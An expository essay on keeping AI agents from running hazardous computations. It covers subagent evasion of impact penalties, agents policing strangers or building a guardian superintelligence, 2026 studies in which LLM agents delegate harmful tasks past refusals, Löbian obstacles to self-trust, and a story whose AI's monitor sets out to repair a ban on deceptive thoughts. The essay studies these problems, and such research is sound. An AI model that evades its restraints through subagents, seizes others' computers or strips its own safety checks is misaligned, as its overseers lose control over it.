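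- **Using the main task as the auxiliary goal.** Turner suggested this because the agent could then no longer hold down its measured ability without giving up something it wants. Armstrong replied that the agent could still build a subagent, do nothing and have a penalty of zero.
- **Counting the subagent's abilities too.** The builders would have to define a subagent in advance. Armstrong compares a subagent that can only go straight ahead to a rolling boulder, and asks what it would mean to suppose that the boulder had decided to turn south.

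In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. Armstrong thought subagents were only one instance of a wider fault. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions in any way.

### What carries over to hazardous computations

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, calls a measure *indexical* if it is defined by what the agent itself can do. It concludes that subagents can defeat an indexical penalty on gaining abilities but not one on losing them. A measure that compares billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, is non-indexical, and its result is the same whether the agent or a subagent caused a change.

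The own-computation form is indexical in much the same way, and the agent can escape it by sitting idle while something else does the reasoning. This is much easier than the evasion Armstrong's robot needs. The robot's penalty concerns abilities, so it has to program its subagent to respond correctly to things that will never happen. A hazard penalty concerns computations that actually take place, so the agent only needs something else to run them.

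Armstrong's robot also has to give up some control over its subagent. If the subagent obeyed its orders, the robot could send it to the red button, and the subagent's abilities would count as the robot's own. An own-computation agent can keep full control of its subagent if the utility function identifies the agent's computations by the program that runs them.

Builders might respond by applying the penalty to every computation under the agent's control. That would give the agent a reason to build subagents it can't control, which could be worse than having no penalty, especially if those subagents were going to simulate a hostile mind.

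The hazard problem is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require a definition of a subagent. The boulder is a difficulty for Armstrong because he needs to know what a subagent could have done. To count hazardous computations, builders need to know only which computations ran and which of them were hazardous, though that is still hard.

### The trouble with counting everything

The obvious repair is therefore the any-computation form of the penalty, which removes the gain from delegating. Its drawback is that the agent would also want to stop strangers' simulations, even though each has a 98% chance of being harmless.

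The expected harm soon far exceeds what the agent can gain from its real work. If strangers run 10,000 such simulations a year, the agent counts an expected harm of 200,000, while it can gain at most 10 from the contract. It would neglect the contract and accept a loss of 50,000 to gain control of the strangers' computers. A more capable agent could do more of this.

With these numbers, giving less weight to other people's computations can't prevent delegation without also producing some policing, because the utility function applies the same weight to subagents and strangers. Let w be the weight on any hazardous computation that the agent doesn't run itself. Delegating is then worth 6 − 20w, so w has to be at least 0.3 to deter it. At that weight, the agent would still give up as much as 6 to stop each stranger from running such a computation.

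One of Armstrong's readers ran into the same difficulty after suggesting that the attainable-utility penalty drop its comparison with doing nothing. The reader noticed that the agent would then want to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The any-computation form makes an agent *clingy*, Turner's term for one that stops other people from having effects that it should merely avoid itself. The own-computation form lets an agent get others to have those effects for it, which Turner calls *scapegoating*.

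A narrower concern can also lead to drastic action, as with Yudkowsky's AI that builds a superintelligence to keep itself in its box. Suppose an own-computation agent sees a 2% chance that one of its later versions will accidentally run a computation that does harm of 1,000, an expected harm of 20. If it can remove this risk by giving up 3 to build a powerful guardian, it expects to gain 17, even if the guardian has no hazard penalty and constantly simulates people. An any-computation agent would at least count the guardian's computations.

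Arbital suggests that people who want an AI to stay in a box should first consider how to build one that cares only about what happens inside the box. Such an agent would have no motive to police anyone. But if it objected to hazardous computations only inside the box, it would not object to moving them outside, and it would have a motive to do so whenever it could use the answers.

### Counting only what the agent causes

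Between these two forms is a penalty on the hazardous computations that the agent causes. Let H(a) be the expected harm from hazardous computations anywhere if the agent takes action a, and H(∅) the expected harm if it does nothing. A simple version of the penalty is

max(0, H(a) − H(∅))

Building the subagent raises H by 20, so delegation is worth −14 again. The stranger's simulation would run anyway, so it adds nothing. Without the maximum with zero, the agent would gain 20 for each simulation it prevented and would go back to policing. The builders would also have to apply the formula to each computation separately. If they applied it to the total, the agent could cancel the penalty for running one hazardous simulation by blocking a stranger's.

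The agent has to count all the later harm when it builds the subagent. Once the subagent exists, it will run the simulation even if the agent does nothing, so H(a) and H(∅) are then equal. If the agent waited until the simulation started to count the harm, its action would add none compared with doing nothing, as with Armstrong's idle robot.

**Foreseeable side effects** are the first serious test. Suppose the agent's user builds data centres, and the contract will make computing cheaper for thousands of customers, a few of whom will run hazardous simulations. If the agent counted every simulation it helped cause, it might refuse almost any work that made people more productive. If it counted only simulations it intended, it could avoid the penalty by telling a subagent to find out what the engineer will do, without intending any particular method.

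Counting whatever harm the agent *foresees* seems a reasonable compromise, but it matters what "foresees" means. If it means the agent's best estimate of the real harm, the agent has no reason to avoid learning more, by Good's argument. But if only explicitly predicted harm counts, the agent can reduce its penalty by not asking how its subagent works.

The agent could also use **hired experts**, paying a consulting firm 4 to predict the engineer's answer. If the consultants just ask people who know the engineer, hiring them is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If there is a 10% chance that they will run the simulation instead, the agent should subtract 2, which leaves 4. It would still hire them, but it would pay up to 2 more for a reliable promise that they won't simulate anyone. This is roughly how a conscientious person would behave. A carelessly designed penalty would not cover the consultants' methods,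 because the consultants chose those methods themselves. *Low impact agency* makes the related point about impact measures that an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building a subagent.

**Purchased answers** are the hardest case. Suppose a firm has already simulated the engineer and offers the result for 4. Buying the answer doesn't cause the harm, which is already done, and the purchase is worth 6. But the firm may have run the simulation because it expected the agent to buy the result. If the agent always treats finished simulations as harmless to buy, anyone can keep profiting by running them in advance.

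To avoid this, the agent would have to judge its policy of buying such answers rather than each purchase separately. If the policy leads the firm to run one simulation per sale, each purchase is worth 10 − 4 − 20 = −14. A similar problem arises if two agents order the same answer and the firm would run the simulation for either one alone, because each agent can correctly say that its own order made no difference.

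People judge cases like these using a complicated set of ideas about responsibility. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined that Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. Responsibility depends on many things, including Carl's age, and the commenter suspected that a robust impact measure would need to be similarly complicated. Turner disagreed. He thought responsibility was a distraction in impact measurement, and that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

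Turner may be right about measures intended to limit an agent's power. But an agent can run a hazardous computation, or pay for one, without becoming noticeably more powerful, so even if we limited its power, we would still have to decide which computations to attribute to it.

### Desires that do not refer to the agent

In a forum discussion about the preferences of advanced AIs, one commenter made a more general argument that supports the any-computation form. An AI with a preference against *personally* committing murder won't necessarily build a successor with the same preference, the commenter argued, whereas an AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants them too. The commenter compared purely personal preferences to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be glad to let another person pick them up, and might even choose to lose the feeling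 if it got in the way.

A desire is *non-indexical* if it doesn't refer to the agent that has it. "I want there to be no suffering simulations" is non-indexical, while "I want not to run any" is indexical. The commenter argued that indexical desires need extra machinery to pass to successors. The own-computation form includes some of that machinery for later versions of the agent, but none for subagents.

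The other participant wondered whether an indexical desire could last if it included a sense of responsibility. For example, you have been a bad friend if you build a robot that murders your friend, even though you didn't do the killing yourself. The participant acknowledged that this idea might have loopholes or fail under closer philosophical scrutiny. The commenter agreed that it could provide a lot of stability, but thought that the versions with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences.

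The cases above support the commenter. Each repair to the causal penalty, such as counting a subagent's later computations or the effects of a buying policy, makes the agent care about more of what happens in the world. Even after all the repairs, the agent still gets no credit for preventing harm it didn't cause. That stops it from policing strangers, so this limit seems worth keeping, though nobody has shown that an agent would preserve it through repeated redesign.

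### Whether language models pass their restrictions on

Language-model agents already delegate work to subagents, and in 2026 several groups measured what happens to restrictions when they do. The groups studied limits on actions and refusals of harmful requests, not penalties on thinking. Because the agents had no penalty to escape, the results mostly concern careless handling of restrictions.

*MasDrift* (2026) sets a sensible standard for these systems, under which delegation may copy or narrow the authority that the user granted but never widen it. Agents often fail to meet this standard even when no one is attacking them. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one agent read a user's request and write instructions for other agents, which then made a decision. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the decision broke one of the user's requirements in 62.5% of runs when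 the instructions were in free text and in 56.2% when they were in a structured format. Two other models did much better with the structured format, at 2.8% and 8.3%.

An agent can also know a rule and not learn that it applies. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave models simulated bank compliance cases, with the full policy in every prompt, and counted how often one component found a relevant fact but left it out of its reports to the others. When a fact had to pass through two handoffs, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 9 of 16 facts in a fixed pipeline and 22 of 26 when a coordinating agent assigned work to subagents. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18 in the same two setups. A single agent lost nothing because it had no handoffs. The samples are small, and both models handled very few cases correctly overall. A subagent might likewise have a good rule against simulating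 people and not know that the "decision process" it has been told to run is a person.

A handoff may also mention a restriction without presenting it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a reviewing agent had correctly noticed a missing approval, then had models write the handoff in various styles. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document anyway. When the handoff put off responsibility for the problem, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Sun and colleagues chose the styles, so these figures don't measure how often agents would weaken a restriction on their own.

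In a set of damaged handoffs, restoring the restriction with a full description of the missing approval, who could grant it and what to do meanwhile reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. So current subagents mostly obey a restriction if they are told about it clearly, but an agent pursuing the forbidden result would have no reason to tell them.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of delegation as a way around a refusal. It tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then with a subordinate running on the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the tasks alone. When it could delegate, it passed on 65.3% of them with the harmful intent intact, and its subordinate fully carried out the instructions in 77.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% with a subordinate, because the delegating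 agent refused most tasks outright.

The increases are hard to interpret for two reasons. The delegating agents were also under pressure to finish, such as from a deadline, and that pressure alone could have weakened their refusals. And the subordinate's score measures whether it carried out the instructions it received, which the delegating agent had sometimes rewritten to remove the harm. GPT-5 passed on harmful intent in only 2.0% of tasks, yet its subordinate scored 36.7%, so some of that work may have been harmless. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because most of the instructions it passed on were still plainly harmful.

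Chen and colleagues also had ordinary software, rather than the models, check the final decision against a list of the user's requirements. This reduced violations by Qwen3-8B from 56.2% to 14.6%, and to zero when the list was guaranteed to be correct. Such a check would come too late for a hazardous computation, because the simulated engineer would already have suffered by the time the subagent reported a decision. Checking the subagent's instructions beforehand wouldn't be enough either, because they might not mention a simulation. The detector would have to examine each computation before the subagent ran it, and an agent with an own-computation penalty would have a reason to build the subagent without a detector.

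## Trusting a successor whose thoughts cannot be checked

An agent that cares about hazardous computations will want its successors to avoid them, but it has to work out whether a successor will do so before building it. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent can evaluate its successor's policy exactly. A real agent usually can't. If it could work out in advance everything the successor would think, it would gain little by building the successor.

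In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that the agent has to plan to some level of detail and trust its future self to figure out the rest. Researchers call this *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent judges a successor by reasoning abstractly about how it makes decisions, without working out each decision. Classical Bayesian decision theory can't easily represent this, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could know that its future self will choose well only by knowing what that future self will choose.

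This research doesn't concern hazard penalties, but it could be useful there. An agent that checked its successor's thoughts by running them would also run any hazardous ones. If it reasoned about them abstractly instead, it might be able to approve the successor without causing the harm it wants to prevent.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an especially strict version of the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, where agents act only when they can prove that the action is acceptable. A design *tiles* if its agents approve successors of the same design, generation after generation.

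The mathematician Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a compact account of the difficulty. Agent 1 reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It has a goal G and takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve G. It is considering whether to build Agent 2, which follows the same rule and uses the same system. Agent 1 might argue as follows:

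1. Agent 2 acts only on proof. So if it takes an action b, S proves "if Agent 2 does b, then G".
2. Agent 2 will take some action.
3. So S proves that whatever action Agent 2 takes will achieve G.
4. Whatever S proves is true.
5. So building Agent 2 will achieve G.

Agent 1 may be able to establish the first two lines by studying Agent 2's code, and the third follows from them. The fourth line is the problem, because Agent 1 relies on S for every decision and S can't prove that S is reliable.

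### Löb's theorem

Write □A for "S proves A". The fourth line requires S to prove □A → A for every statement A on which Agent 2 might act. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any such system,

if S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

So S can guarantee that its proofs of A are trustworthy only when it can prove A anyway.

Ahrenbach (2024) gives the proof line by line in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if S proves this sentence, then A". Arithmetic can express self-referential sentences like this, so S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Ahrenbach then assumes that S proves □A → A.

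1. By the definition of ψ, S proves □ψ → □(□ψ → A).
2. S can prove that it reasons from an implication and its first half to its second half. So S proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A).
3. S can check any given proof, so whatever it can prove, it can prove that it can prove. So S proves □ψ → □□ψ.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □ψ → □A.
5. By the assumption, □A → A, so S proves □ψ → A.
6. But □ψ → A is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ.
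7. Since S proves ψ, it also proves □ψ.
8. Lines 5 and 7 together give A.

If S could prove the fourth line of Agent 1's argument for every statement A, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including both "this simulation is harmless" and "this simulation is not harmless". This is the *Löbian obstacle*. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction.

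Agent 1 could still build Agent 2 if it had already proved that everything Agent 2 might do would achieve G, but then it wouldn't be relying on Agent 2's judgement.

A real agent searches only for proofs up to some length, but this limit doesn't simply remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded version of Löb's theorem by Andrew Critch. Let φ[k] be a statement that depends on a length limit k. Suppose S can prove that, for all large k, φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then φ[k] does have such a proof for all sufficiently large k. The theorem is also useful for showing that some programs will cooperate. If a program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate, the theorem implies that two copies of it cooperate.

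*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem about how much longer the shortest proof of A can be than a proof of □A → A. The answer would affect how useful trust could be to a proof-based agent. If the proof of A is never much longer, an agent that can prove □A → A, and so justify trusting its successor about A, would need little more work to prove A itself. If the proof of A can be vastly longer, trust might still save a lot of work.

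### Letting the second agent think but not act

The obstacle also affects a machine that only uses another machine to help with its proofs. Weaver imagines a machine that is allowed to take an action once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The first machine can then establish that A is provable but can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, because the machine may find a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

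Letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A would not cover every case. The machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that S proves each statement in an infinite list, but be unable to prove that all of them are true. For example, S can prove that, for each number n, S proves "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction". Together these statements amount to the consistency of S, which S can't prove.

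Weaver deals with all these cases by adding a predicate for *assertible*, which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. His axioms lead from A to "A is assertible" but not from "A is assertible" to A. Because of this restriction, the system can consistently prove that all its theorems are assertible. The machine treats "A is assertible" as permission for any action that A would permit. Weaver proved that if the axioms of the original arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible.

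Permission to build an independent agent is harder to get, because the machine has to approve every judgement the new agent might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the new agent prove theorems and report them, but not act. The machine then only has to accept individual reports, which the new rule allows. A self-modifying machine could do something similar by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

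Limiting an assistant's actions gives no protection when the thinking itself is the harm. If the assistant in the contract example only simulated the engineer and reported the answer, the expected harm would still be 20. Limiting what the machine may rewrite would help if the protected code included the hazard detector and every program had to pass through it to run. But the machine then wouldn't be free to redesign itself, so this wouldn't show whether it would choose to keep the penalty.

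### What the other ways out give up

One way to let the second agent act is to give it a weaker system than the first. Let S₁ be S₀ with the added assumption that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ make the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can trust a successor that uses S₉, which can trust one that uses S₈. After ten generations, the agent uses S₀ and has no weaker system in the series to give a successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, whereas a self-improving agent wants to prove more. If the assurance about a hazard penalty depended on such a chain, some later agent would eventually have to stop building successors or build them without the assurance.

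Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which an endless sequence of agents can approve one another without any falling below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver called them clever but nonstandard, and offered another with the same character. In his version, Agent 1 has to prove that an action makes G assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G), rather than that the action achieves G. Agent 2 has to prove the same with κ₂, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When Agent 1 reasons about Agent 2, it adds one "assertible" to Agent 2's κ₂, which gives the κ₁ it needs.

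Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever. Weaver's axioms avoid this problem by never giving the κs definite values, and he suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. If S is consistent, then so is any finite collection of these axioms, and therefore so is the whole set. However, no agent in the sequence proves G outright, and the system has no rule for getting from "assertible" back to "true". If G included avoiding hazardous computations, the agents would have the same indirect assurance about those. Weaver assumes without proof that his earlier results still hold in this larger system.

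An agent could instead trust its successors without a reason. *Embedded Agency* calls the result the *procrastination paradox*. Such agents tend to be consistent, but they are untrustworthy and put off tasks forever because they can always do them later. If an agent with a hazard penalty knew of a flaw in its detector, it might leave the repair to the next version, which would leave it to the one after that.

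Other approaches replace proof with probability. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system can approximate its own probabilities to any desired precision, but can't determine them exactly.

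The agent avoids a paradox because it doesn't know its own probabilities exactly. The paradox would come from sentences such as "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent knew that it gave this sentence 0.4, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 1. If it knew that it gave the sentence 0.6, it would know that the sentence was false and should give it 0. It can consistently give the sentence exactly 0.5, as long as it can't tell whether its own probability is 0.5 or slightly less.

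Demski and colleagues point out that no real computer could run this system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial way around the obstacle and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a hypothetical program that estimates quantities by weighing heuristic arguments. The program might raise its estimate of a quantity after learning that a good argument exists for the quantity being large, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, though nobody understands such a program clearly enough to be sure. An agent with a hazard penalty might be able to use such a program to learn what a dangerous line of reasoning would show without carrying it out. That would avoid a process hazard but not a content hazard.

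*Logical inductors*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are a more developed proposal. They assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improve those probabilities as they compute. An agent passes a traditional test of rational belief if nobody can offer it bets that are certain to lose it money. A bookmaker with more computing power could always beat a limited reasoner, so logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner easily.

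Logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs. Roughly, if an inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability of at least 0.9, it would now give the statement about that probability or higher. This doesn't require a proof that its later reasoning will be correct. But the result concerns long-run behaviour, and Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

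The theorem also concerns what the inductor believes and doesn't limit what it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors exist by using an algorithm that considers an ever-growing collection of programs as possible traders in a market for beliefs. *Computation Hazards* argues that Solomonoff induction could run a hazardous program, and the same argument suggests that this algorithm could too, though only at an unrealistically large scale.

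Ahrenbach instead removes a step that Löb's proof needs. In standard logics of belief, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. This principle corresponds to the third line of the proof above. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can consider self-referential sentences, then constructs two logics without this principle. In one of them, an agent believes a statement only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows the statement.

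Ahrenbach has no result about successors, and the agent loses some of its knowledge of itself. This loss would matter for a hazard penalty because an agent might believe that a certain simulation is hazardous without believing that it believes this. It could then avoid the simulation, but it couldn't argue that an exact copy would avoid it too.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

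In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modification. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify it. They hope that similar theorems will show when humans can trust AI systems and when an AI would leave humans free to correct it. For now they offer mathematical sketches about idealised agents.

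These agents use *updateless decision theory*, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent does whatever it would have committed to before it learned what situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the ordinary agent would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay, while an updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

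Demski and colleagues first prove a simple result for a version of the theory in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. They assume *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired robot would. Both policies have the same utility under policy fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

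Here the agent settles everything in advance and leaves nothing to its later self, so this isn't Vingean reflection. Dai's original version of the theory is more realistic because the agent chooses each response separately while uncertain about the others, but the agent can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, red looks better, even though pressing green both times would earn the most.

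Demski and colleagues' main theorem is that such an agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under these assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and can't force further modifications.
- Making a modification has the same value as acting identically and already having the new response.
- If the agent leaves a later decision to its future self, it expects to do at least as well as if it chose the best pair of present and later actions now.
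- The later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent knows what rule its later self will use, though not which action the rule will select.

This theorem describes Vingean reflection, since the agent trusts decisions it can't foresee. Demski and colleagues admit that the third assumption is very strong, because it resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also think realistic theorems will have to keep some limit on self-modification. An agent can't learn by experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

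*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third assumption by allowing an error of up to ε. If the other assumptions hold exactly, any self-modification looks better than the best alternative by at most ε. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, an agent that learns from repeated experience can reduce the average error to zero.

That would help with ordinary mistakes, but it would give weak protection against rare and terrible ones. If the agent has made √T serious errors by step T, then after a million steps it has made 1,000 of them, even though the average is only one per thousand steps and still falling. The result also requires the agent to see its rewards. A simulated person's suffering doesn't appear in any reward the agent observes, so the agent might never learn that the simulation was bad. One version of the result also requires the agent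 to explore, which could mean trying hazardous computations to find out how bad they are.

The main theorem is also limited because it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still be indifferent to doing so, as a satisficer can be indifferent between another satisficer and a maximizer. The theorem therefore shows that the agent is reflectively consistent, but not that it is reflectively stable.

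### Approving how a successor thinks

The fairness assumption is the most direct obstacle to using these theorems for a hazard penalty, because such a penalty punishes an agent for how it thinks. Demski and colleagues explain the assumption by saying that it would be unfair to punish agents for the details of how they think. Without this assumption, an environment could defeat any tiling theorem by punishing agents that tile.

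Suppose two successors would read the same file about the engineer and sign the same contract, but one would use a rough statistical model and the other would run the simulation, with its expected harm of 20. They behave identically, so policy fairness requires the agent to value them equally, apart from any difference in how much computing they use. An agent whose utility function includes the harm values the first successor 20 more than the second, which violates policy fairness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Policy fairness can hold for the rule form, but only because the agent's utility function gives the harm no weight.

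One possible repair is to treat computations as actions, as Russell and Wefald did, so that two policies count as behaving identically only if they run the same computations. However, the agent must also think to decide which computations to run, and that thinking isn't among those actions. The repaired theorem would need to assume that this thinking is harmless. That is plausible if a small, fixed procedure chooses the computations, but much less plausible if a capable agent thinks hard about which ones to run.

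Proof-based agents have a similar gap. Agent 2's rule prevents it from acting without a proof, but does not restrict how it searches for one. Adding "and no hazardous computation occurs" to G would restrict only its actions, so the search could still run something hazardous before the agent acted. The agent would need a proof to license the search itself, and finding that proof would take another search.

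The agent might do better to prove something about its successor's structure. Suppose the successor's code sends every program through a filter before running it, and no part of the code can change the filter. The agent might prove this without assuming that the successor reasons correctly, just as an engineer can show, without predicting where anyone will go, that a lift won't move with its doors open. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof. But if the successor may replace the filter whenever it judges another better, the agent has to trust that judgement, and Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle again.

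Any general method of inspecting successors has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every update that is an improvement and reject all others. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, because a gate that was wrong at most a third of the time could be converted into an exact one, which is impossible.

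The general version of this theorem assumes that a program's score depends only on its inputs and outputs, so it doesn't directly cover a hazard penalty. But the same construction seems to work. A successor could consult the agent's test and simulate a suffering person only if the test clears the successor. If the test clears it, the agent has approved a hazardous program. If not, the agent has rejected a harmless one, provided that consulting the test is itself harmless.

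The agent can still use a test that sometimes rejects safe successors. Moser and colleagues also show that guarantees are possible if the gate evaluates a limited number of candidates for a limited time. However, their method simulates the candidates, and an agent worried about hazardous computations needs to avoid doing that. The guarantee also covers only the score from this limited evaluation. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one.

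### Distrusting oneself about one subject

A hazard penalty may also require an agent to distrust itself on some subjects. Suppose the agent expects that thinking about distant superintelligences could corrupt its beliefs. It should then trust its successor about bridges and contracts, but not if the successor concludes that simulating a superintelligence is safe.

Selective distrust conflicts with the self-trust of logical inductors. If a mature inductor learns that it will later assign a probability of at least 0.99 to "this simulation is safe", it already assigns roughly that probability now. An agent with selective distrust should keep its probability low even after learning this. The conflict disappears if a hostile mind has tampered with the successor, because the later beliefs no longer come from the process that the theorem describes. But the agent would have to know whether tampering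 had occurred, and it couldn't tell from the successor's confident report.

An agent that acts only on proof can't avoid the obstacle by limiting its trust to safe subjects, because Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately. The agent's formal system S can't prove "if S proves that this bridge will stand, then it will stand" unless S can prove that the bridge will stand.

Probabilistic agents have more freedom to distrust only some of a successor's conclusions, but they can't choose which ones by subject alone. Suppose a successor recommends the risky contract. It might have based this on the engineer's past work, which would be fine. Or it might have decided that a distant superintelligence would punish the user for signing the safe contract. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same advice about an ordinary contract, so the agent has to know which one the successor used. Vingean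 reflection is meant to spare the agent from following its successor's reasoning, but selective distrust requires some knowledge of that reasoning.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem has the same difficulty, because some of its assumptions cover every pair of observations. Suppose the agent expects that if it received a message from a simulated superintelligence, it would choose an action that seemed best but was actually worth −1,000. The agent doesn't trust its later choice as the theorem requires, so the theorem no longer implies that it won't modify itself. If discarding the message is worth 0, the agent might rewrite its response to that observation so that it always discards the message.

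So distrust doesn't necessarily make a penalty less stable. It could give an agent a reason to strengthen its precautions, at least those about hostile minds, where it expects its own judgement to fail. But the theorem doesn't show which modifications such an agent would make, or whether it would stop at the useful ones. An agent that misjudged where its reasoning was unreliable might guard against the wrong thoughts, or even against the evidence that would correct its mistake.

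### The theorem that builders would need

Let C be the class of hazardous computations, and suppose agent A's utility function counts the harm they do. Builders would need a theorem showing that, for every successor or subagent B that A would choose to build,

P(B, or anything that descends from B, runs a computation in C) ≤ δ

where δ is some very small probability. The theorem would also have to show that A's own reasoning about whether to build B meets the same limit. Nobody appears to have proved anything like this, and it would rest on several premises that are also unproved:

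- **A safe detector.** A must have a way to recognise members of C, or at least a useful class of programs outside C, that does no harm while it runs.
- **A weaker fairness assumption.** It must let utility depend on which computations occur. The thinking that selects those computations must also be harmless.
- **Trust with exceptions.** A must be able to trust B on permitted subjects while distrusting it on others, even when the same conclusion could come from either kind of reasoning.
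- **A strict preference.** A must prefer successors that avoid C to those that don't. The existing tiling theorems show only that an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself.
- **Coverage of subagents.** The theorems of Demski and colleagues describe an agent changing its own later responses. A proof would have to extend to separate programs, including those that A can't fully control.
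- **Errors that don't accumulate.** If each generation has an independent chance of one in a thousand of losing the restraint, the chance that at least one of a thousand generations loses it is about 63%. The chance of failure would have to shrink from one generation to the next. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves each time, the total stays below one in 500 however many generations follow.

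The fairness assumption may be the easiest of these to repair, since builders could use a small procedure to select computations and study it in advance. Trust with exceptions looks much harder because it requires explaining when an agent can rely on a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it, even though some of that reasoning may come from a subject on which the agent knows it can't trust itself.

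## What happens when the agent examines the penalty

A hazard penalty could also last because the agent never reconsiders it. A rule-form agent that expects a hundred decisions like the one about the engineer would gain 895 by deleting the penalty, but it will keep the penalty until it thinks of deleting it and works out the gain.

### How an agent could find its own block

*Deep Deceptiveness* describes how an agent might come to notice such a restraint. The AI in the story gets around a ban on deceptive thoughts by translating its problem into a network, and later discovers the ban.

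The AI sends experiments to a biology laboratory and has noticed that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. People are causing the delays by reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't work this out because its detector shuts down thoughts about reviewers. It also has no memory of the times people rejected its instructions. Extrapolating from the delays, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years, so the problem seems urgent.

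The AI's thinking about the delays keeps stopping. A monitoring process decides that the AI merely failed to schedule some follow-up questions and schedules them, but the follow-up stops too. The monitor then tries the network, which works but is poorly suited to this job. To find out what went wrong, the monitor translates the successful thoughts back into ordinary terms. They all translate cleanly, so the AI wasn't missing any knowledge. The monitor then examines the stalled thinking directly, finds that thoughts on certain topics don't run normally, and sets out to repair them.

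The AI never looks for a restraint or objects to one. A reviewer of the essay singled out this idea, that a control system can look like an error to the agent it controls, and hoped someone would develop it with less reliance on stories.

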